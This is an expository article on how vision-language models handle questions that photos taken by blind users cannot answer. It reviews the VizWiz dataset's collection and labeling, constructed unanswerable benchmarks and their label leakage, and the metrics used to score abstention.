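# Teaching Vision Models to Recognize Questions a Photo Cannot Answer

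## Why some photos cannot answer the question asked

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Blind people use it to read everyday things, such as a letter, a can or an oven dial, by photographing them with a phone and asking what they say. Often the photo does not contain the answer. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) published 31,173 pairs of photos and spoken questions that blind people had sent through a phone app called VizWiz. One person asked, "When is the expiration date?" The sighted workers who later looked at the photo agreed that the question was unanswerable, meaning that nobody could find the answer in that photo. Workers judged 28.63% of the questions in the collection unanswerable.

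A system given this photo and question could guess a date. It could decline to answer because the evidence is too weak, which researchers call abstention. Or it could make a retake request, asking for another photo and ideally telling the user what to change, such as turning the package over. A guess might be right by luck, but the user cannot tell whether it is, and may eat the food or throw it away based on it.

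### How a model answers without evidence

Be My AI, ChatGPT and Gemini, which many blind people now use for such questions, run on vision-language models (VLMs). A VLM takes an image and text and writes a text reply one small piece at a time. At each step, it picks a continuation that its training has made likely, given the photo, the question and the words so far. This procedure does not check whether the photo contains the information needed to answer. After the words "The expiration date is", the likely continuation is a date, even if the photo doesn't show one.

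Training also pushes models towards answering. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, explains that in most VQA datasets of the time, every question had an answer in the image, so systems trained on them always gave one. Asked "What color is the horse?" about a picture with no horse, such a system could reply "brown" with high confidence. For recent VLMs, He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, hypothesize that the later stages of training make models more likely to answer by rewarding helpful, detailed replies. They also found that the internal states of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, so a model that fails to abstain may still have detected that the question was unanswerable.

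The wording of a question also gives away a lot about the answer. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes models relying on that wording and on memorized knowledge, and all eleven VLMs it tested did worse on questions written to give away less. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other 2025 models questions about an image without supplying one. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Most did so in 90% to 100% of cases once the researchers added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use. The invented details included license plates and expiration dates. Models can evidently give specific, fluent answers without any visual evidence, though these rates do not carry over to bad photos, because a missing image is not the same as a blurred one.

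### What goes wrong

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) asked crowd workers to mark the faults in 39,181 photos from VizWiz users. Five workers looked at each photo, and a fault counted if at least two of them chose it. One photo could have several faults.

| Fault | What the workers looked for | Share of photos |
|---|---|---|
| Misframing | Parts of a necessary item lie outside the picture | 55.6% |
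| Blur | The picture is blurry | 41.0% |
| Rotation | The viewer has to turn the picture | 17.5% |
| Too dark | Too little light | 5.6% |
| Too bright | Too much light | 5.3% |
| Obstruction | A finger over the lens, or another object, hides the scene | 3.6% |

Obstructions and bad light do the most damage, though they are not the most common faults. Workers could not recognize the content of 14.8% of all the photos, but the share was just over 40% for photos with an obstruction or bad light. It was about a quarter for blurry photos and just under a fifth for misframed ones. Rotation did little harm (8.3%), presumably because a sighted viewer can tilt their head. These judgments are all partly subjective, and a few photos that workers had marked as free of faults also counted as unrecognizable.

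A sharp, well-lit photo can also lack the answer. If the user photographs the front of a box and the cooking instructions are on the back, measuring blur or lighting won't detect the problem. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) put low-quality images and good images that lack the answer in separate categories. They note that some people's answers in the second case are guesses.

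Some questions could not be answered by any photo, however good. Davis uses a snapshot of a picnic and asks whether the woman in the center has perfect pitch. VizWiz users asked more practical questions, such as where they could buy the light in the picture. Davis also lists questions with a false premise, like the one about the absent horse, and argues that the best reply is to deny the premise. A blind user who asks about a can that isn't in the photo may simply have misframed the shot. "There is no can in the picture" is then both a correction and a hint about where to point the camera.

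The right reply therefore depends on why the question can't be answered from the photo. If the photo is blurry, the model should suggest holding the camera steadier. If it shows the wrong side of a package, the model should suggest turning the package. If the question is about something a photo can't show, such as perfect pitch, the model should say "I can't tell from a photo".

### The same photo, a different question

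A question is answerable if the photo holds enough evidence to answer it, so answerability depends on both the photo and the question. He and Chen write the pair as *x* = (*i*, *q*), where *i* is the image and *q* is the question, and label *x* "answerable" or "unanswerable". The label can change when a different question is asked about the same image.

A blurry photo of a medicine bottle can answer "What color is this?" but may not answer "What is the dose?", because blur can make small print unreadable without destroying color. Brady, Morris and colleagues make the point about color in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (2013), and add that people can sometimes fill in what is missing. For example, a pink bottle on which only "Pept" is visible is most likely Pepto Bismol. That inference is reasonable for the product's name but not for the dose.

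A photo can also look defective and still answer the question. The developers of VizWiz added a detector that warned users when a photo was too dark, but they pointed out that it inevitably fails when someone photographs a black sheet and asks what color it is.

In data from Chiu and colleagues, photo quality is only loosely related to whether a question can be answered. Overall, 28.7% of questions were unanswerable, compared with 58.7% of those with an unrecognizable photo. But only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions had an unrecognizable photo. A filter that rejected every such photo would therefore miss about seven in ten unanswerable questions, and about four in ten of the questions it rejected would be answerable. The four-in-ten figure may be partly noise, because the "unrecognizable" and "unanswerable" labels came from separate rounds of labelling. Even so, a quality check alone is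 a poor substitute for looking at the question.

### From human helpers to AI

In *VizWiz* (2010), Bigham, Jayant and colleagues built an iPhone app that sent a photo and a spoken question to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Eleven blind people tried it for a week and asked 82 questions. Only 55 of the questions (67.1%) could be answered from the photos; 17 photos were too blurry and 9 too dark. The first reply took a little over two minutes on average.

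Some workers wrote "I can't tell", and many advised the user on how to take a better picture, as one would now want a model to do. Bigham and colleagues also counted a reply as correct if it accurately explained why the photo was inadequate, and by that standard 86.6% of first replies were correct. But people also guess. When one user asked for the temperature of an oven, three workers gave 425, 400 and 450 degrees for the same photo. Only the one who said 425 mentioned that the image was hard to see.

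The app went public in May 2011. Brady and colleagues report that 5,329 users asked 40,748 questions in the first year. They sorted a random 1,000 of these by type. In 41%, users wanted an object identified, and often asked only "What is this?" Another 24% asked for a description, such as the color of a shirt, and 17% asked for text to be read. The remaining 17% were mostly failed recordings, so a bad recording can make a question unanswerable, as a bad photo can. Only 18% of the photos had no problems with blur, lighting, framing or composition.

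Among the 25 most active users, requests to read text rose from 4% of questions in their first week to 46% in their most recent week. The sample is small (five questions per user from each week), but it suggests that users shift with experience towards the questions that require the most from a photo.

Users also had help taking photos that could answer their questions. When one person asked "How do I cook this?", helpers replied that the box was mostly out of frame to the right and that the instructions were likely on the other side. After more than ten minutes and a series of photos, the user got the oven temperature and cooking time.

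Automatic tools then took over much of this work. In *Microsoft's New iPhone App Helps Blind People 'See' What's Around Them*, Eadicicco (2017) reported the launch of Seeing AI, a free app that describes nearby people, text and objects. Be My Eyes, which had connected blind people with sighted volunteers since 2015, announced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)* (2023). By September of that year, the company was rolling it out to hundreds of thousands of users, according to *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023).

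Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools in March 2025 for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. About three-quarters used Be My AI to identify products, and 70% used Seeing AI. Half still got remote help from sighted people at least once a week. More than 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, and just over a quarter said the same about expiration dates. But their photos may not be legible enough for this. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medication packages were legible.

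### Guessing and over-abstention

A system can guess at an answer the photo does not support, or it can decline a question the photo does allow it to answer, which is over-abstention. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. He and Chen tested three closed commercial VLMs on questions about ordinary photographs. When the models were asked only to answer, they abstained on 16.3% of the unanswerable questions. When the models were asked to judge whether each question was answerable, they correctly identified 94.9% of the unanswerable questions but only 68.4% of the answerable ones.

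A model that abstains too often makes people retake photos that had nothing wrong with them. Most people in the survey by Garg and colleagues already needed two or three photos to learn what they wanted about a product, and two-thirds of those who answered the question about the hardest part said it was taking a good photo. Needless refusals may also push people to ask a human for help with something they would rather keep private.

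A user can tell when a model refuses to answer, but a guess sounds like any other answer. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 blind and low-vision people to spot the mistakes of an app that named household products. They caught about half, and did no better on a second attempt. The app was a simple object recognizer with only 15 products to choose from, so the share may be different for a VLM, but the task would surely still be difficult. Users can't tell two cans of the same size apart by touch or weight. One respondent to Garg and colleagues had canned pears that the tool called peaches, in a household where the husband was very allergic to peaches. Another heard medicine names that were completely different from those on the packet.

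Users who suspect an error may misjudge its cause. In the interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), people often blamed low-stakes mistakes on their own camera aim or lighting. With an unanswerable photo, they would be partly right because the photo was bad, but the model also erred by answering instead of telling them so.

Users can check AI descriptions, but doing so takes extra effort. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm high-stakes readings such as medication labels. More than half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. *More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, found AI descriptions least trustworthy where users had no other way to check them, which was often why they had turned to AI.

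## Collecting photos and deciding which questions count as unanswerable

To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need photos and questions that someone has already labeled answerable or unanswerable. For photos taken by blind people, this labeling began with the VizWiz dataset in 2018. Its labels depend on the photos themselves, but also on which photos the researchers could publish and on the voting rule they had to choose.

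### From 72,205 questions to 31,173

The VizWiz app collected 72,205 questions from 11,045 users in its first four years. Users who had agreed to share their questions anonymously asked 48,169 of them. Gurari and colleagues first removed information that could identify these users. Crowd workers typed out the recorded questions so that the dataset contains no voices, and the team re-saved every image to remove hidden data such as the user's location. The team then discarded 14,796 questions.

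| Reason for discarding | Questions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two words in the question | 7,477 |
| Crowd workers saw a face, name, address, card number or similar | 4,626 |
| Experts saw personal information that the workers had missed | 895 |
| Experts suspected personal information in a cluttered scene | 725 |
| Experts suspected that image processing could reveal personal information in a poor photo | 578 |
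| Location, indecent content or other | 495 |

About half of the discarded questions were therefore empty or failed recordings, unrelated to privacy. Subtracting the discarded questions leaves 33,373, but the published dataset has 31,173, and the paper does not explain the difference of 2,200.

The 578 poor photos matter because the dataset exists to collect photos like them. In a trial described by Gurari, Li and colleagues in their *Supplementary Materials*, three of the experts checked 1,000 random questions and marked 64 for removal, but in 44 of those cases only one expert had done so. Most disagreements were about questions where the experts were unsure, such as those with poor photos or complex scenes. The team then added categories for both and chose to remove too much rather than too little.

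Even if all 578 of those questions were unanswerable, restoring them would raise the unanswerable share only from 28.6% to about 29.9%. The loss of legible private photos is probably more serious. The filter targeted prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, so a model can do well on VizWiz without reading many of the documents where an error would harm the user most. The empty recordings, almost 16% of the shared questions, also matter for estimating how often a live app gets a question it can't answer.

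### Ten replies and a voting rule

The original users had received answers from a mix of crowd workers, software, email and social media. Gurari and colleagues collected new ones, asking ten crowd workers in the United States to answer each question with a brief phrase. They told the workers that blind people had taken the photos, and offered two special replies meant to separate bad photos from good photos of the wrong thing. Workers were to write "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor to answer the question, for example all white, all black or too blurry, and "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the image.

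For their main figure, Gurari and colleagues combined the two replies, counting a question as unanswerable if at least five of the ten workers gave either one. Under this rule, 28.63% of questions were unanswerable.

Later in the same paper, a breakdown by answer type lists 34.6% of questions as "unanswerable", 4.8% as yes/no, 1.69% as number and 58.91% as other. The paper does not state the rule behind this breakdown. Each question probably took the type of its most common answer, which can have fewer than five votes. A third figure, 28%, is the share of photos that at least two workers called unsuitable, and it is easy to confuse with the first figure.

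The choice of rule can change a question's label, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user photographs a milk carton and asks when it expires. Three workers reply "unanswerable", one replies "unsuitable image", two write "March 12", and the last four write "March 17", "May 12", "March" and "12". The question is answerable under the at-least-half rule, because only four of the ten workers gave up. It is unanswerable under the rule that uses the most common reply, because that reply is "unanswerable". If the worker who wrote "12" had given up too, the question would be unanswerable under both rules.

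| Rule | Milk carton, four of ten give up | Milk carton, five of ten give up |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the replies (28.63% of VizWiz) | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| Most common reply (probably the 34.6%) | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| At least seven of ten | Not clear enough to use | Not clear enough to use |

The last rule comes from He and Chen, who wanted only clear cases when they took unanswerable questions from VizWiz for training. The rule makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the borderline photos a model most needs to practice on.

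Of these rules, only the most-common-reply rule depends on which answers the other workers gave. If the six workers who answered had all written "March 12", the date would almost certainly be legible, since people rarely guess the same date by chance. If they had written six different dates, they were probably guessing, like the workers in the previous section who read three temperatures off one oven. The question counts as answerable in both cases under the at-least-half rule. Under the most-common-reply rule, it counts as answerable in the first case but not in the second, where "unanswerable" has three votes and each date has one.

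### Why people disagree

People disagree about most VizWiz questions, and only about 3% received ten answers that were identical letter for letter. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* covers the remaining 29,921 questions and another 15,034 from VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions sighted people wrote about ordinary photographs. Five workers looked at each photo, its question and its ten answers, and ticked every reason they saw for the differences. A reason counted if two of the five chose it.

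Most of the disagreement was harmless. Across both datasets, workers blamed an ambiguous question in 81.3% of cases, different levels of detail in 72.9% and synonyms in 68.3%. If one person writes "money" and another "10 dollar bill", both are correct. Careless or malicious answers, a common worry for researchers who use crowd workers, accounted for about 1%.

The two datasets differed most in photo quality. Workers blamed a poor image for 23.8% of the disagreements in VizWiz, against 2.6% in VQA 2.0. They could choose a separate reason, "answer not present", for good images that don't show the answer, but they often chose it together with "low quality image". The study measured this overlap with an index from 0, when one reason makes another no more likely, to 100, when the other always comes with it. For VizWiz, the link from "low quality image" to "answer not present" scored 44. The link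 from "invalid question" to "answer not present" scored 89, so workers also tended to choose those two reasons together.

The two special replies in VizWiz, "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", are hard to use for telling a user what went wrong because both can apply to the same photo. If the label on a can is blurred and half out of the picture, one worker may write "unsuitable image" and another "unanswerable", and both are right. Merging the two replies into one category makes the annotations more reliable, but they no longer show why the question couldn't be answered.

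### Labels for the photo itself

In 2020, Chiu and colleagues asked workers directly about the quality of the same photos, without showing them the questions. Each worker either described the photo in one sentence or clicked a button to say that its quality was too poor to recognize the content. The worker then ticked any faults they saw from the list in the previous section, or "other", or "none". Workers could zoom in and rotate the photo.

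A label needed only two of the five workers' votes, so a photo could receive contradictory labels. For example, 48.4% of the photos were labeled as having no faults and 55.6% as having a framing fault. These shares total 104%, so at least 4% of the photos must have both labels. Likewise, a photo counts as unrecognizable if two workers couldn't recognize it, even if the other three described it. That may be one reason why, as the previous section reported, about four in ten questions with an "unrecognizable" photo were answerable. Chiu and colleagues sorted questions into three exclusive classes: answerable, unrecognizable, and recognizable but lacking the answer. When a question was labeled answerable but its photo was labeled unrecognizable, they classed it as answerable, which cut the unrecognizable share from 14.8% to 8.7%.

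### Evidence that is missing and evidence that is hard to read

"Unanswerable" can mean that the photo lacks the evidence or that a particular reader can't make it out. If the expiration date is on the bottom of a carton and the photo shows only the front, no reader can find it. But if the date is in the photo and too blurred for ten crowd workers to read, a better reader could still recover it.

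An "unanswerable" label stays true as models improve if the photo lacks the needed information, but it may not if the information is there and people couldn't make it out. The VizWiz team implicitly accepted this when it removed 578 photos for fear that image processing would reveal details that people couldn't see. Nobody had a reason to remove blurred dates and product names, so the published dataset presumably still contains some that a current model might read but workers in 2018 could not. A test that uses the old labels would count a correct reading as a failure to abstain.

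People can also answer some questions that a model can't. Suppose workers read a date easily, but a small model confuses 3 with 8 in that typeface. The question is labeled "answerable", so the test counts abstaining as over-abstention, even though it is the best thing this model can do.

It is hard to say how many VizWiz labels are out of date. Questions about photos that are all black or show the wrong side of an object are still unanswerable. The labels for blurred text are less certain, and a model's answer is difficult to check because the dataset doesn't record what was printed on the package. If a model answers "March 12" where ten people saw a smear, it may have read the date or made it up. Agreement between several models wouldn't show which, because they may guess in similar ways, but a second, sharp photo of the same package would.

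Until someone relabels the data, it would help to report results separately for questions where most workers wrote "unanswerable" and those where most wrote "unsuitable image". If a new model abstains less than older ones only in the second group, it may be better at reading poor images. If it also abstains less in the first, it is more likely guessing.

### Making questions unanswerable on purpose

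Other researchers avoid some of these doubts by building unanswerable questions themselves, usually by starting with an answerable question and breaking it.

One way to create unanswerable examples is to change the question. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) took questions from VQA 2.0 and replaced a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel". Odd wording would reveal the change, so they dropped any question to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a much lower probability than to the original. They also inserted negations, because a question like "What is the man not holding?" has countless answers. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) used a language model to rewrite questions for their test set, MM-AQA. Some of the new questions are about an object that isn't in the picture, and others are about a year that the document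 doesn't cover.

Another way to make a question unanswerable is to damage or swap the image. Guo and colleagues blacked out the object the question was about, covered it with a patch of background such as floor, or substituted a similar photo without that object. TUBench, a test set that He and Chen describe, includes math problems about tables with some cells blanked out. MM-AQA, which draws on college-level exam questions and long documents, has the widest range, with 22 kinds of change to images and questions. To make it, Madhusudhan and colleagues scattered 20 black rectangles over a figure, blurred it heavily, hid pages of a document and corrupted numbers in tables, among other changes. Their software chose a change that suited each question, so that it would not, for example, crop a picture the question didn't depend on.

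Changing the answer options can also make a question unanswerable. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced MM-UPD, a multiple-choice test with three kinds of broken item. In the first, the correct option is missing. In the second, the options have nothing to do with the question, such as "seven" and "nine" for a question about a car's color. In the third, the question doesn't fit the image.

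Two newer datasets use unedited photos. For VAD-R (September 2026), He and Chen had a large model write questions about everyday photographs. The questions seem reasonable, but the photo can't settle them, such as a count of objects that partly hide each other. A second model checked 4,066 of these questions and passed only 926. For VB, Tripathi (2026) retook each photo with one physical change, such as moving closer to a sign or shifting the object that blocked the view. Each item asks whether something is visible or readable, so the answer to "Is the sign text clearly readable?" might be no for the first photo and yes for the second.

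A question deliberately altered to be unanswerable may still have an answer. People can often infer a masked object from its surroundings, and a question changed to ask about a tunnel instead of a bridge may still be answerable if the photo shows both. After Guo and colleagues made their changes, more than 4,000 crowd workers judged whether the items were answerable, with at least three workers per item and the majority deciding. In the version that He and Chen analyzed, only 5,991 of 11,036 items were unanswerable.

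Some constructed labels also depend on how well a model can read. Madhusudhan and colleagues accepted a broken question when two VLMs both judged it unanswerable, and sent disagreements to people. Three annotators then checked a sample and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable labels. The labels therefore seem reliable for now, but stronger models could undo some of the damage. One change divides the brightness of every pixel by 15, which makes a picture look black to a person. An ordinary image file would still keep up to 18 levels of brightness per color, so a model that can run image-editing code could recover much of the picture. Another change adds a false note to a document that still contains the correct figures, and arguably a careful reader should trust the figures and answer.

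VAD-R could have the same problem. Models judged 52% of its unanswerable questions to be unanswerable at least partly because the relevant detail is too small or low in resolution. A human expert checked 100 test questions and found 93 of the annotations fully correct.

### Guessing the label from half of the question

The way unanswerable items are constructed can give away their label. For example, if every unanswerable item has a black box in the picture, a model can learn to abstain when it sees a black box, without comparing the picture with the question. Researchers call this label leakage.

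He and Chen measured how well half of an item predicts whether the full item is answerable. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, either the question with its answer options or the image alone, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have begun to reply. They then trained a small classifier to predict answerability from that state. Neither half should be enough to tell, so on a fair test set the classifier would be about as accurate as always choosing the more common label.

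| Test set | Always choosing the more common label | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 53% | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench | 51% | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 53–54% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | 50% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Some subsets are worse than the averages. On the MM-UPD items with a missing option, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time from the text alone, perhaps because deleting an option leaves a shorter list. On TUBench's table problems, the text was no help, but the classifier was right 99.7% of the time from the image alone, because blank cells appear only in the unanswerable versions.

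The 98.1% text-only accuracy on MM-UPD items whose options have nothing to do with the question is not a flaw, since anyone can see the mismatch without the picture. These items test whether a model will reject a bad set of choices, which has little to do with whether it can tell that a photo lacks the answer. The MM-UPD items closest to a blind user's problem are those whose question doesn't fit the image. On those items, the text gave no help (50.0%) but the image did (74.7%), which He and Chen attribute to the mismatched photos coming from different sources.

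The table also shows that, by this test, UNK-VQA leaks hardly anything through its text, although He and Chen mark one of its results as a warning. That result is 61.5% text-only accuracy on the masked-object items, the highest for any type of item in the dataset. But exactly 61.5% of those items are unanswerable, so a classifier that always said "unanswerable" would do just as well. VAD-R does no better, and its result is partly explained by filtering. He and Chen had already used the same Qwen model to remove questions whose wording gave away the label. A different model might still find clues in the remaining questions.

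VB has a different weakness. It tests each pair of photos with a question and a reworded version that reverses the claim. If all four combinations were scored, neither the photo nor the wording alone would reveal the answer. But the main score leaves out the fourth combination, and the correct label is "true" for two of the remaining three, so a system that always answers "true" scores two-thirds. Abstaining is never the correct label on these items. VB therefore measures whether a model detects that something has come into view, and it can show when a model abstains unnecessarily but not when it fails to abstain.

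Leaky test sets are still in use. *Dr. No* (November 2026), a paper on making VLMs abstain, reports results on both UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. The risk is greatest for methods that train on such data, because training rewards a model for using any clue that predicts the label.

Guo and colleagues object that many unanswerable items in VizWiz are too easy for a model to spot because the photo has so little to do with the question. The 2018 results partly support them. A classifier that saw only the photo scored 64 for average precision, which measures how well it ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. Random ranking would score about 29. Adding the question raised the classifier's score to 71.7. Unlike a black box over the object, bad photos are something a model will meet in use, and they do make questions harder to answer. But a model may score high by recognizing bad photos alone,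 even though workers could recognize the content of the photo for most of the unanswerable questions in VizWiz.

### What real and constructed photos each test

Real photos have faults that are hard to imitate. Chiu and colleagues ran five existing quality-scoring programs, some of them trained on artificially distorted pictures, on the VizWiz photos. None of the programs could separate recognizable photos from unrecognizable ones, because the scores for the two groups overlapped so heavily. Real photos also often have several faults at once, whereas a constructed item usually has one kind of damage. Of the unrecognizable photos, 71% were blurry and 71% were badly framed, so many must have been both.

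The questions also differ. VizWiz users spoke their questions aloud, couldn't see what they had photographed, and sometimes lost the beginning of the recording, which left questions like "oven set to thanks?" Constructed sets tend to contain questions that are easy to generate and check. In VAD-R, 44% of the questions are about counting, while fewer than 2% of VizWiz questions have a number as their answer. Constructed sets also tend to have about as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. In VizWiz, under a third are unanswerable, so a balanced test understates how much a model that abstains too readily would annoy real users.

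Researchers can't use VizWiz to determine what caused a failure, though. If a model answers a question about a blurry, badly framed photo of the wrong side of a box, they can't tell which of the three problems it missed. Constructed sets can isolate one problem, and some keep the original item for comparison, so researchers can check whether the model abstains because evidence is missing or would have abstained anyway. Constructed sets also cover situations that are rare or absent in VizWiz, such as a long document with a missing page. The VizWiz photos also come from phones of 2011 to 2015, whose cameras probably took more dark and blurry pictures than current ones do.

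Tripathi's method of photographing the same scene twice would address several of these gaps if someone applied it to blind people's own photos. A legible photo of a milk carton, taken after a failed one, would show the actual date, and therefore whether a model that answered from the failed photo had read the date or guessed. None of the datasets above contains such pairs taken by blind people. VB's photos show student housing and the streets around a New York campus, and sighted viewers set the standard for what is visible in them.

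## Measuring whether a model abstains when it should

A score for a VQA model that can abstain has to cover both the answers the model gives and the questions it declines. Researchers combine these in different ways, so the same replies can score well on one measure and poorly on another. The score also depends on the instructions the model received about abstaining and on the rule for deciding whether a reply was an abstention.

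### What VizWiz accuracy rewards

The usual score, VQA accuracy, compares a model's reply with the replies of ten crowd workers. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, give the formula:

accuracy of a reply = min(number of workers who gave the same reply ÷ 3, 1)

The scoring program leaves out one worker at a time, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. A reply therefore scores 0.3 if it matches one worker's answer, 0.6 if it matches two, 0.9 if it matches three, and 1 if it matches four or more.

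On VizWiz, "unanswerable" is one of the replies a model can match. In the milk carton example from the previous section, a model that replies "unanswerable" scores 0.9, because three workers gave that reply. A model that makes up the date "March 17" scores 0.3, because one worker wrote the same date. "I can't read the date because the photo is blurry" is the most useful of the three, but it scores 0 because no worker used those words.

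"Unanswerable" is also such a common reply that it can dominate the average. Gurari and colleagues published the accuracy of several 2018 models separately for each type of answer. The table shows the results for one of these models, which they trained on VizWiz alone. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of answer | Share of questions | Model's accuracy | Percentage points of overall accuracy |
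|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 0.805 | 27.9 |
| Other | 58.91% | 0.264 | 15.6 |
| Yes/no | 4.80% | 0.597 | 2.9 |
| Number | 1.69% | 0.262 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to about 46.7, close to the published overall accuracy of 46.5%. About 60% of that accuracy comes from the model answering "unanswerable". Its accuracy on the other questions combined was only about 29%.

Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. The same kind of network scored 13.7% when Gurari and colleagues trained it on the ordinary photographs of VQA 2.0, which offer little training in replying "unanswerable". The score more than tripled when they trained it on VizWiz instead, but about three-quarters of the gain came from unanswerable questions. The model had mostly learned when to abstain, which is useful, but someone who saw only the two overall scores would probably conclude that it had become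 much better at interpreting blind people's photos.

Even people averaged only 75% accuracy when Gurari and colleagues scored each worker's answers against those of the other nine.

### One hundred questions, three systems

The other measures are easier to compare on a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

- System A answers everything and gets 50 questions right.
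- System B abstains on 24 unanswerable and 10 answerable questions. It answers the other 66 and gets 47 right.
- System C always abstains.

B gives 19 wrong answers: 13 to answerable questions and 6 to unanswerable ones.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50% | 47% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 70.6% | 30% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 80% | 100% |
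| Abstention F1 | 0% | 75% | 46.2% |
| Coverage | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| Risk | 50% | 28.8% | undefined |
| Effective reliability, cost 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Effective reliability, cost 10 | −4.50 | −1.43 | 0 |
| Decision utility | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Average precision, "unanswerable" as positive | 30% | 62.5% | 30% |
| Average precision, "answerable" as positive | 70% | 87.9% | 70% |

A has the most correct answers, B scores best on most of the other measures, and C has the highest recall and is best if wrong answers are penalized heavily.

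### Precision, recall and F1

These three measures look only at the decision to answer or abstain:

abstention precision = correct abstentions ÷ all abstentions

abstention recall = correct abstentions ÷ unanswerable questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For B, precision is 24/34 and recall is 24/30.

Recall alone is the easiest measure to game, since C gets 100% without looking at a photo. This happens with real models too. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open VLM LLaVA correctly declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, more than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini Flash. But it also called almost all of 1,000 ordinary questions from VQA 2.0 unanswerable.

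Precision falls when a model abstains needlessly, but it also depends on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. B abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and one in seven answerable ones. At those rates, its precision would be 85% on a balanced test, with equal numbers of each. In an app where only a tenth of questions were unanswerable, it would be 38%, so most of the abstentions users saw would be needless. Precision figures from balanced test sets therefore probably overstate precision in everyday use.

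F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. If all 47 of B's correct answers became wrong, its F1 would still be 75%. Some papers also report abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was correct. A model that never abstains can still score high on this measure. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses 600 VizWiz questions, of which 62% were answerable, so a model that never abstained would score 62%.

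Errors in the labels also affect all of these measures. Huh and colleagues hired experts in describing images for blind users to answer the same 600 questions. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labeled unanswerable based on the original crowd workers' replies. They also failed to answer 61 of the 370 questions labeled answerable, sometimes because they didn't recognize the object. A model that abstained on the same questions as the experts would have a precision of only 68%, a recall of 57% and an F1 of 62%.

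### Coverage and risk

Whitehead and colleagues took two other measures from research on classifiers that can decline to answer:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk = total error on the answered questions ÷ questions answered

When answers can be partly right, the error on each one is 1 minus its VQA accuracy. Neither coverage nor risk alone shows how good a system is. System A has full coverage but is wrong half the time, while a system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have zero risk.

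Coverage and risk are more informative together, because a developer can often lower risk by accepting lower coverage. Suppose A and B are the same model, which gives each answer a confidence score, but B withholds the 34 answers with the lowest scores. B loses 3 of A's 50 correct answers and avoids 31 of A's 50 wrong ones. Each cut-off gives a pair of values for coverage and risk, and plotting all the pairs gives the risk-coverage curve.

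Coverage at a fixed risk, one point on this curve, is the largest share of questions the model can answer without its risk passing a chosen limit. If the model could answer 20 of 100 questions before its risk passed 5% and 40 before it passed 15%, its coverage would be 20% at 5% risk and 40% at 15% risk. Whitehead and colleagues found that the best VQA models of 2022 were over 70% accurate on VQA 2.0, but when the models used their own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% with at most 1% of their answers wrong.

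The choice of risk limit can reverse a comparison between models. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, tested CLIP-ViL and OFA-Base on VQA 2.0. CLIP-ViL had more coverage at 1% risk (5.0% against 3.5%), but OFA-Base had more at 5% risk (45.6% against 33.8%). Coverage at very low risk also seems to be unstable, since a few confident mistakes can use up the whole error allowance. When Dancette and colleagues trained OFA-Base on somewhat more data, its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, but its coverage at 1% risk rose from 3.5% to 14.9%.

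Coverage at a fixed risk is also calculated at the best cut-off, which the developer can find only by knowing the correct answers to the test questions. In practice, the developer has to choose the cut-off on other data, and Dancette and colleagues warn that a cut-off chosen for a certain risk doesn't carry over to a different kind of data. For example, a cut-off chosen on sharp photos could let through many more errors on blurry ones.

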